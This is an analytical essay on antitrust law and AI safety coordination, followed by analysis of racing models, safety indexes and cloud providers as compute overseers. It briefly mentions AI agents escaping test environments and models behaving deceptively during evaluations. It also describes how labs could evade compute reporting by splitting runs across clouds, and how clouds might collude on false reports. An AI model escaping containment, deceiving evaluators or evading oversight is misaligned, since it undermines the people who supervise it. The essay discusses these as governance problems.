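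The complaint also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. This seems unfair, since it would penalise a company for raising a legal problem in public. But plaintiffs in a civil case under section 1 have to prove an agreement, not bad intent, and *Interstate Circuit* (1939) gives them some support on that point. In that case, a cinema chain asked eight film distributors for the same restrictions, in letters that each named all eight. The Supreme Court allowed the inference of an agreement because each distributor complied knowing that the others had been asked to do the same.

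The distributors had changed their contracts, though, so the plaintiffs in *Buist* will need to show that the labs did more than praise an essay. Altman's endorsement of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements is not a promise to delay a model. Lehane's several weeks of talks are more promising for the plaintiffs, because nobody outside the companies knows what the participants discussed. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the internal documents they now lack. No ruling had been reported as of December 5, 2026.

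### Washington's response

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Huamani reports that he called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises large technology companies, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

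Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that expects no law for several years might want permission to coordinate in the meantime.

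The administration later called the campaign "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go much further than a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

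### How section 1 treats agreements between rivals

Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Judges have seen enough of these agreements to presume they are harmful. Agreements to restrict output are usually illegal *per se* too, because scarcity also raises prices.

Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then offer a justification that competition law recognises, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well, or that the harm outweighs the benefit. Most plaintiffs lose at the first stage, so the outcome often depends on which of the two rules the judge applies.

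The labs would most like to defend slowing down together by arguing that slower development is safer. The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would produce cheap, hurried designs, and that people would die when buildings and bridges failed.

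The Court held that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It did not dispute that bad engineering kills people, but under its ruling an industry that thinks competition makes its work dangerous has to take that argument to a legislature.

Safety can still matter in an antitrust case. The Court accepted that professional rules may be lawful when they help a market work better. A shared test showing which AI models leak patients' records would help hospitals choose between suppliers, which benefits competition as well as patients. A safety defence fails when the supposed benefit comes from reduced competition.

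This distinction is awkward for AI because many of the worst risks fall on people who aren't customers. Someone who pays for a chatbot might prefer the faster, riskier model even if it helps someone else build a botnet that harms strangers. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and competition by itself does nothing to reduce it. But the usual response is a law or a tax, and *Professional Engineers* gives competitors no authority to set the rules themselves when the law is missing.

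### Four kinds of agreement

Agreements described as "safety cooperation" carry very different legal risks. In a 2021 law review article mainly about EU law, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued that cooperation between AI developers could help make AI safe but might breach competition law, and they suggested ways for companies to reduce that risk. In the United States, the legal risk depends largely on whether each lab stays free to decide what to build and when to release it.

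**Sharing incident reports.** A lab whose agents escape from a test environment could tell its rivals how they got out and how to prevent another escape. The labs would not be agreeing to make or sell less, so courts would apply the rule of reason, and the benefits are obvious. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies, that it would not challenge a plan to exchange information about cyberattacks.

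The danger is that an incident report might also reveal when a model is due for release, how capable it is or which customers have been testing it. The labs could remove such details themselves or send reports to an independent body that does so. They could also publish the reports, which would give smaller labs the same warning as large ones and make the reports harder to use as cover for a private understanding.

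Labs could also agree on common tests for whether a model helps people make biological weapons or behaves deceptively during evaluations. This is ordinary standard-setting if each lab remains free to release a model that scores badly. It might even increase competition, since customers could compare models' safety as easily as their prices.

But competitors can rig a standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited people to pack a meeting of a fire safety association and vote down plastic pipes. They said plastic was a fire hazard, and they also stood to lose sales to it. An AI test could do similar damage if it required tools that only the largest labs have, or assumed that a company keeps its model on its own servers, which no developer of downloadable models can do.

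Under a **joint release threshold**, the labs would promise not to release any model that failed the common test. This agreement would keep products off the market, so the legal risk is considerably higher. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason if outside experts had set the threshold, the threshold concerned a specific danger, and a lab could release its model as soon as it fixed the problem. A vague promise to hold back models that are "too powerful" would be much harder to defend.

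Each lab could avoid the antitrust problem by independently adopting and publishing a threshold for slowing down, which the others could then copy. Companies may legally reach the same decision independently, but a promise to wait only if the others do draws suspicion, and that is the promise a cautious lab most wants to make.

The labs might agree to a joint cap on pace, such as releasing a major new model no more than once a year or limiting how fast they increase the computing used in training. This looks most like an illegal agreement, because its whole purpose is to make progress slower than it would be under competition.

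Antitrust authorities have already pursued carmakers over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of conspiring to delay equipment to reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies had agreed to hold back an improvement that would have protected the public, whereas the labs would be holding back something they consider dangerous. The moral difference is large, but it would provide little legal defence after *Professional Engineers*.

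The claim in Amodei's essay that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" would be especially useful to a plaintiff. From a safety point of view, this is why coordination might succeed where unilateral restraint fails, but a competition lawyer might read it as a promise that no lab will lose customers by offering a worse product. A court might hesitate to call a cap illegal *per se*, because judges have little experience with such agreements, but the labs would probably still lose under the rule of reason.

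### Legal routes short of an exemption

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller adds that the existing routes differ in how much protection and oversight they provide. These differences matter because a government promise not to sue does not stop customers from suing.

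| Route | What it might cover | Protection from the US government | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Incident reports, common tests, perhaps a threshold | Good in practice, but the Justice Department can change its mind | None |
| FTC advisory opinion | The same | Good until the FTC withdraws it | None |
| Standards body | Common tests, perhaps a threshold | Some, because courts weigh the benefits | Limited damages for the body, but not for its members |
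| Informal talks with officials | Advice and separate promises by each lab | None by itself | None by itself |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Whatever the government approves as necessary for national defence | A legal defence | A legal defence |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department considers only proposed conduct, so a letter could cover a new system for sharing incident reports but not the talks that Lehane said were already under way. The FTC's advisory opinions work in much the same way. Both agencies can choose to act quickly, as in 2020, when they promised to answer companies' questions about joint work on Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

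Customers' lawsuits are a serious deterrent even when the government is friendly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million subscribers convince a jury that an agreement made their service worth $1 a month less for a year. The damages would be $240 million, which the law would triple to $720 million. Each defendant is liable for the full amount, so a lab cannot protect itself by playing a minor part, and its lawyers might well advise it to stay away from a useful meeting.

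Standards bodies offer a more public setting for coordination. A 2004 law guarantees that courts will judge these bodies under the rule of reason, and lets them avoid triple damages if they notify the government of their work, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. A law on joint research, passed in 1984 and later extended, does protect participants, and could cover labs that design a safety test together. It generally wouldn't cover a promise to limit their separate research, which a cap on pace would require.

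Talks run by the government would still carry antitrust risk. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued in their defence that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. Amodei's suggestion that the government merely "enable" the labs' conversations would not give the labs immunity either, unless a statute authorised the conversations.

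One such statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for actions under those agreements. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. In theory, the government could even approve a cap on AI development, but an administration that calls the exemption campaign "moat-digging" is unlikely to do so.

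The White House has so far organised a much milder agreement. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because a company can audit its models without slowing down, an accord like this creates little antitrust risk, but it also doesn't solve the problem the employees described in July.

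### What antitrust experts prefer

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters. One stressed that the answers should be prompt, and another wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

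The experts' reasons are more informative than the balance of opinion, since the Chamber chose the experts and does not say how many answered. One warned of a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise, and arguably barred by *Professional Engineers*. This expert argued that if officials could excuse a restraint because it made AI safer, they might next excuse one because it protected jobs or served some other cause of the day. The same expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can withdraw guidance that has become outdated.

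At least one respondent would accept an exemption, and thought any explicit coordination needed either that or guidance, since tolerating it without clear limits could become a slippery slope. Another wanted regulation in advance and said the major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe.

Agency guidance would work well for incident reports and common tests. It can do little for a cap on the pace of AI development, because the agencies would probably have to say that such a cap is illegal.

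Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they still want the labs to compare notes on dangerous models. They propose a structure for these safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

### The case for a waiver

A lab that delays a model for six months of safety work loses customers to a rival, and may lose some of its researchers and investors too. If the rival then releases a model with the same flaw, the careful lab has lost a great deal without protecting anyone. Researchers have studied this problem using formal models of races between developers. An agreement that makes every lab wait could fix it, but this is the kind of agreement that section 1 of the Sherman Act is most likely to forbid.

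The July statement is decent evidence that this competitive pressure is real, since its signatories work in the labs and know what happens when someone suggests a delay. It isn't conclusive, because employees can overestimate how much their company would lose by delaying, and a company that blames competition avoids explaining its own choices.

The plaintiffs in *Buist* argue that a competitive market will produce responsible companies. Amodei supplies some of the best evidence for this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he also thinks competition can push labs to cut corners, and both effects are plausible. Publishing safety tests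 may help a lab attract good researchers, but that benefit is less likely to make up for half a year of lost sales.

Supporters of a waiver can also point out that waiting for Congress is risky. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm is 6 to 12 months away, a law passed in 2029 will be too late. His forecast is uncertain, and his company would benefit from a slowdown on the right terms, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that the concern has some basis.

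### The case against one

Critics can oppose a waiver without doubting anyone's sincerity. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down.

A cap on pace could preserve that lead. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability and improves by 2 points a month, while a challenger scores 90 and improves by 3. The challenger catches up in ten months. If both agree to improve by no more than 1 point a month, the challenger stays 10 points behind for as long as the cap lasts. A threshold might instead erase the lead. If nobody may go beyond 105 until better safeguards exist, the leader has to stop at 105, and the challenger catches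 up in five months instead of ten. A threshold can still exclude small companies, however, if the tests are very expensive.

Investors that own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, such as Amazon, might object less to a joint slowdown than investors in only one lab would.

Cartels often collapse because members secretly break the agreement, and labs in an AI pact would face the same temptation. Amodei's embedded evaluators, which he calls "the key step for verifiability" of any commitment to slow down, are meant to prevent this. They would make a safety agreement more credible, but they would also give a cartel inspectors, which most cartels lack. It would therefore matter a great deal whom the evaluators report to. If they send their findings to the government and the public, they can expose a dangerous model without helping one lab monitor another's release plans.

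Rules written by the largest labs might also hurt small developers. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics see the labs' recent safety proposals as partly an attempt to protect their position against smaller rivals. A safety rule can benefit incumbents and still be useful, so showing that Anthropic would profit from a rule doesn't settle whether it is needed.

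### A narrow waiver and a law on pace

A waiver for sharing information about dangerous behaviour would be the easiest to justify, because it would remove the fear of lawsuits without letting labs restrict what they sell. Mills mentions a bill along these lines, introduced in July by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, which would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. Congress passed a similar exemption for cyber threats in 2015, which explicitly did not permit price-fixing or market-sharing. An AI version could also let small labs join, let officials attend, and expire after a few years unless Congress renews it.

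But the labs need a waiver least for the conversations, since careful information-sharing is probably already legal. They need one most for the cap on pace, which would also be the most dangerous agreement to leave to the companies. It would be better for Congress to set the same limit for every lab by law, because each lab would then be obeying a statute and wouldn't need to make a deal with its rivals. Congress would also decide how strict the limit should be and whether it applies to start-ups, after hearing from people who don't own shares in a lab.

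Amodei's November essay moves in this direction by proposing federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the overall pace of development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

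Large labs could still shape legislation in their own favour, because antitrust law generally protects companies that petition the government, even when they do so to hurt a competitor. But a bill's text is public, and opponents can try to amend it. Until a bill passes, each lab can slow down on its own, publish its reasons and test results, and measure how many customers it loses as a result.

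## Would separation weaken the capacity to make AI safe?

If separation made AI companies compete harder, as its supporters hope, it could increase the pressure to cut corners that Amodei fears. It might also leave labs with less money and computing power for safety work.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain what safe development requires. A lab has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Safety research extends the range, and testing shows how close the frontier is to the edge of it. If the frontier is about to leave the range, the lab has to hold back. In practice, a lab needs computing power and specialist staff for the research, security to stop others from stealing its models, the ability to delay a release, and outsiders who notice when it should have delayed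 one and didn't.

### Computing and staff

If a court split Google Cloud from Gemini, Gemini's developers would have to buy computing from another company, probably at a markup. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a hypothetical lab that puts 50% of its computing into making models more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. If computing became 5% more expensive and the lab's budget stayed the same, it could buy about 95% of what it had before. If it protected capability research and customers, it would have almost nothing left for safety. Most labs would spread the cut more evenly, but safety research brings in little revenue, so managers have a weak commercial reason to defend it.

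A company that owns a cloud can always sell its computing power to customers instead of using it for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic do their safety research largely on rented machines. A rule that reserved a minimum share of computing power for safety research would protect this work more directly than keeping Google intact.

Competition between labs would also limit the benefit of more safety computing. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25% at three competing labs cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit is lost because the labs respond by putting even more computing into capability research. If the labs also followed a common rule on pace, the same 25% share would cut the risk to 4%.

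Safety researchers mostly work on models, so separating the layers would keep most of them together. The exceptions are the engineers who secure chips and data centres, who would probably stay with the cloud business. A horizontal break-up of a lab would do more damage because it would divide the safety team.

The greater danger for staff is that funding will slowly shrink, as it did at Bell Labs after it lost its captive telephone customers. But a rich parent company may not pay for safety either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI developers, reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which SpaceX owns.

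### Security of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Large cloud companies already spend heavily on physical and digital security, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that every lab renting from them benefits. A separated Gemini lab could keep renting from Google Cloud and lose little of this protection. But the two companies would then have to agree on who is responsible for which parts of security, and thieves could exploit any gaps in that agreement.

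Security also depends on how many copies of a model's weights exist. Each cloud that runs a model needs a copy, so when OpenAI won the right to sell through any cloud, it also had more places to guard. A horizontal break-up could be worse, because both successor companies would probably receive the existing models, and a thief would need to break into only the less careful one.

Concentration is also risky because a break-in at a cloud that hosts several labs could expose all of them. Some newer chips reduce the risk of renting by letting customers hide code and data even from the cloud's staff. It is hard to say which effect is largest. Companies rarely disclose their spending on weight security, so the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it.

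### The ability to delay a release

Google can pay its AI researchers from advertising revenue while it delays a model for more testing. A lab that rents its computing still has bills to pay during such a delay. About $442 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts are non-cancelable, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

Google also controls distribution, so it can release an assistant months after a rival and still put it in front of Android users. Separation would remove both advantages, so a newly independent Gemini lab might feel more pressure to release early.

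Yet the companies with these cushions have not been noticeably more willing to wait. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger level, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Two of the four own large data centres and distribution channels, while the other two mostly rent. Rivalry between labs seems to affect their willingness to pause more than ownership of data centres does.

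In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this pressure using two companies that each decide whether to release a product now or test it longer. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. If that advantage is big enough, both may release too soon, even though they would earn more together by waiting. But if the products are so alike that releasing one shows whether the other is safe, each company may instead hold back and let its rival take the risk.

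The advantage of being first comes partly from user data and partly from the difficulty of switching products. Competition rules that make switching easier would reduce that advantage. So the EU's new duties on cloud companies, or an order that lets rival assistants into WhatsApp, might make it slightly easier for labs to delay releases.

### Why a race with more teams can be more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

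A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

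s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n) when µ is smaller than e × n. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the risk is 50%, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and the risk is 80%. A team with four rivals probably wouldn't win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking chances.

Adding teams can make the race less risky if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and if capability counts for much more than skimping on safety. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. In this version, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than among two.

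Knowing a rival's capabilities can also increase the risk. In the original two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows the other's capabilities, because a team with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. This is a reason to worry about cloud providers that serve several labs and can see each one's progress.

### What later models change

In Gan's model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. A fixed share goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. A lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the risk its speed creates, since a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. The table compares his results with those of Armstrong and colleagues, using the version of their model in which nobody knows anyone's capability and µ = e = 1.

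| Rival labs | Risk of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues | Risk of catastrophe, Gan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% |

Neither column is a forecast. Gan took the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, but even the direction depends on assumptions. Gan assumes that if every lab moves at a given pace, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab brings its own danger instead, labs may do less capability research as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

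Gan also shows that the risk depends on how much a head start counts. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while keeping all three but making a head start count half as much lowers it to 49%. If that is roughly right, making it easy for customers to switch to a later model could do as much for safety as removing a competitor.

If only one lab slows to the pace that would suit the three labs jointly, its rivals slow down only a little, and the risk falls only to 57%. A rule holding all three to that pace would cut it to 6%, but the most dangerous stage of development would take 69 months instead of 18.

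A horizontal break-up would divide a lab's chips and staff, whereas each extra lab in Gan's model has its own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to a break-up because its firms compete with a fixed pool of resources. With more firms, effort again shifts from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the outcome to be bad for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

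Whether extra money makes labs safer also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has room to spend on both safety and speed, as UChicago Harris (2026) explains, but when there are many, extra resources make the race more dangerous. Nobody knows what the critical number is, so a ban on cloud companies' investments in labs could raise or lower the risk.

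Having few labs doesn't guarantee caution either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models just two firms, each choosing its speed at every moment. When the danger is low and the firms are impatient enough, they race forever. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and slowing down are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

### Separation and the number of labs

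All of these models use the number of rival developers as an input. Splitting one lab into two adds a developer, which would move the industry down a row in the table. Splitting Google Cloud from Gemini leaves the number of developers unchanged. The racing argument against "breaking up Big Tech" therefore applies mainly to horizontal break-ups.

Separation can still affect the number of labs indirectly. Amazon might close Nova rather than sell it, which would leave one fewer lab. But if cloud companies are keeping start-ups out, separation would let more enter. Supporters of separation hope for this, though anyone who believes these models should count it as a drawback.

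Separation could also change the other variables in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose less than an outsider if Anthropic won the race. If two rivals each owned 14% of the other, and this lowered e from 1 to 0.86, the risk at µ = 1 would fall from 50% to 42%. A ban on cross-shareholdings would undo this reduction. The example exaggerates the benefit, since Anthropic owns no part of Google and people may want to win for reasons other than money. Still, competition lawyers worry that shared ownership weakens rivalry, and weaker rivalry might make a race safer.

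Equal access to computing could raise the risk in this model too. If it narrowed the gaps in capability, µ would fall, and cutting corners would decide more races. With three teams and e = 1, lowering µ from 1.5 to 1 raises the risk from 50% to 67%. However, the model leaves out some benefits of access, such as outside researchers who can afford to test AI models. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, which can all punish a lab for carelessness before anything irreversible happens.

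### Are integrated companies safer?

If owning several layers made a company safer, the integrated developers should do better on the AI Safety Index. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and published safety research. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The overall score is an average in which an A counts as 4 and an F as 0.

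In the table, "integrated" means that the developer belongs to a company that owns a large cloud or computing business or a major distribution channel.

| Developer | Type | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Integrated | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Integrated | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | Independent | 0.88 | D− |
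| Alibaba Cloud | Integrated | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | Integrated | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | Independent | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Independent | 0.33 | F |

The five independents average 1.32 and the four integrated developers 1.21. This gap is almost no evidence of a difference between the groups, because 110 of the 126 ways to sort the nine companies into groups of four and five produce a gap at least as large. Without Anthropic, the independents' average drops to 0.99.

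A safety framework is a company's published plan for identifying dangerous capabilities and responding to them. On this measure the order reverses, with the integrated developers' grades averaging 1.35 when converted to numbers and the independents' averaging 1.14. Geography explains the difference better than ownership does. All five American developers have published a framework, while the index recommends that the three Chinese developers and France's Mistral publish a full one.

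Among the American companies, the two independents rank first and second. That is weak evidence for independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI differ from Meta in many ways besides who owns their data centres. Independence might still plausibly help, because a lab with its own board can build safety into its governance, as Anthropic did by letting a trust elect most of its directors. Google DeepMind, by contrast, answers to Alphabet, and the index says it is unclear which body inside the lab could halt a release against its executives' wishes. But OpenAI's leaders can also overrule their safety advisers, so independence makes such a check possible without guaranteeing it.

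A more basic weakness of the index is that it grades companies on what outsiders can see. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and the institute couldn't verify their claims. A company will score badly if it does its careful work in private, and may score well if it publishes a good plan and ignores it.

How a company earns its money might matter more for safety than its structure. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that customers' demand for safety can vary with a company's business model. A bank that runs its accounts on Claude has good reason to ask how Anthropic tests it, while someone using a free chatbot may never think about testing. The Civitas Institute argues that competition can reward well-behaved AI if customers understand the risks, and that disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 help them do so. Customer demand works best for risks that fall on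 the customer, such as leaked data, and poorly for risks to everyone else.

### Cloud companies as overseers

Separation might strengthen outside oversight. Frontier models need so much computing that few companies can supply it, and those suppliers already measure each customer's use for billing. Heim and colleagues propose that suppliers also act as intermediaries for regulators. The suppliers would secure the models they host, keep records, check what large customers are doing and, if the law required it, cut off customers who broke the rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* borrows the idea of customer identity checks from banking.

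The total computation a customer uses is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer actually uses, and the time. If a lab rents 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that speed for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), the total is about 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above that threshold.

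*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies report each customer's total computing use to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year, with billing records as evidence. An earlier Commerce Department proposal, described by Lawfare, covered foreign customers' training runs. A cloud company can often also tell training from other work by the pattern of computing activity. It can't tell what data a lab used or whether a safety test took place unless it sees the lab's code, which few labs would allow. Special hardware may eventually let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else, but it needs more development.

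A lab could also avoid detection by splitting its work. If it divided the run above equally between two cloud providers, each would see only half of the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several, perhaps in different countries. Providers would have to share some information to catch this, which would give competitors a legal reason to discuss their customers. It would be safer for a government office to combine the providers' reports.

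This assumes that the cloud company wants to report honestly. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the cloud company owns the lab or is a close partner, because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny in such cases and mention antitrust law as one way to limit the closest partnerships. Google Cloud, for example, would have little reason to report a Gemini training run that Google's own executives had approved. An independent owner of the cloud business wouldn't share in Gemini's profits and would risk its own licence by lying.

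But an independent cloud can depend on its customers almost as heavily as an owner depends on its subsidiary. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of it. Oracle's share is about $300 billion, all of it from OpenAI. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, got 30% of its revenue from a single customer in the third quarter of 2026, and its competitor Nebius got 33%, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Investors seem aware of this dependence. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6% on October 8, the day a newspaper reported that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had thought, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A company this dependent on its biggest customer would be reluctant to accuse it of anything.

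Only some of the clouds created by separation would resemble CoreWeave. An independent AWS could survive losing a lab as a customer because it would still rent computers to shops, banks and governments. SpaceX's data centres would be in a much weaker position because they would have only one or two large tenants.

Long contracts also give the cloud company some protection, because Anthropic's minimum payments weaken any threat to leave. But AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. A cloud company that cut off a lab on its own suspicion might therefore let the lab end the contract.

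The weakness is greatest if cloud companies have to judge their customers, and much smaller if they only have to report figures. A law could require every large cloud company to report the same figures, leave shutdown decisions to officials, and protect companies that follow official orders from breach-of-contract claims. A lab would then gain little by moving to another American cloud. Officials would still need to inspect the clouds, whoever owned them.

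### Powerful companies and busy regulators

A company that owns several layers may be harder to regulate because the government needs it for other things. Heim and colleagues note that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped defend the Ukrainian government's computer systems and SpaceX supplied satellite internet. An official who wanted to stop the release of a SpaceX model would have to confront a company that armies rely on. Separation would reduce SpaceX's leverage over that decision by moving Grok into a separate company.

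Separation would also give regulators a second source of expertise, which the Defense Department lacked when it relied on AT&T in 1981. An independent cloud company would employ engineers who understand large training runs and have no stake in any particular lab. If a lab claimed that some safeguard was impossible, these engineers could tell an official whether that was true.

Still, a company doesn't have to own several layers to resist regulation. The index finds a gap between reassuring public statements and conduct or lobbying at OpenAI as well as at Google DeepMind and xAI. An integrated company also has more to lose, since a fine of 10% of annual revenue would cost Meta about $20 billion, enough to matter to the people who run a messaging app as well as those who train models.

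A few large labs are easier to supervise than many smaller ones in one practical respect, because few people are qualified to do the work. Suppose a country has 60 evaluators who can judge a frontier model. Five labs could have 12 each. If a court split every lab in two, each new lab would have six, and the evaluators would have to learn twice as many internal systems. Separating cloud companies from labs would not increase the number of labs. Officials would have to supervise some cloud companies too, but those companies' reports would help them decide which labs needed attention.

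Having only a few labs has drawbacks, however. If there were only two, officials might hesitate to stop either one because too many hospitals and businesses would depend on it. Officials would also find it harder to judge what they can reasonably require. When one lab publishes its test results and keeps its customers, other labs can't easily claim that publishing theirs would ruin them. Five labs allow more such comparisons than two, and give evaluators who fall out with one lab more places to work.

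The industry is less concentrated than people in this debate tend to assume. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, under a fairly broad definition, and estimates that the three largest cloud providers hold 63% of the cloud market. An American regulator with a small staff could cover much of the domestic industry by starting with those three providers and using their records to find the largest training runs. Most Chinese developers would be outside its jurisdiction whether or not Google still owned its cloud. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models, while American organisations released 68.
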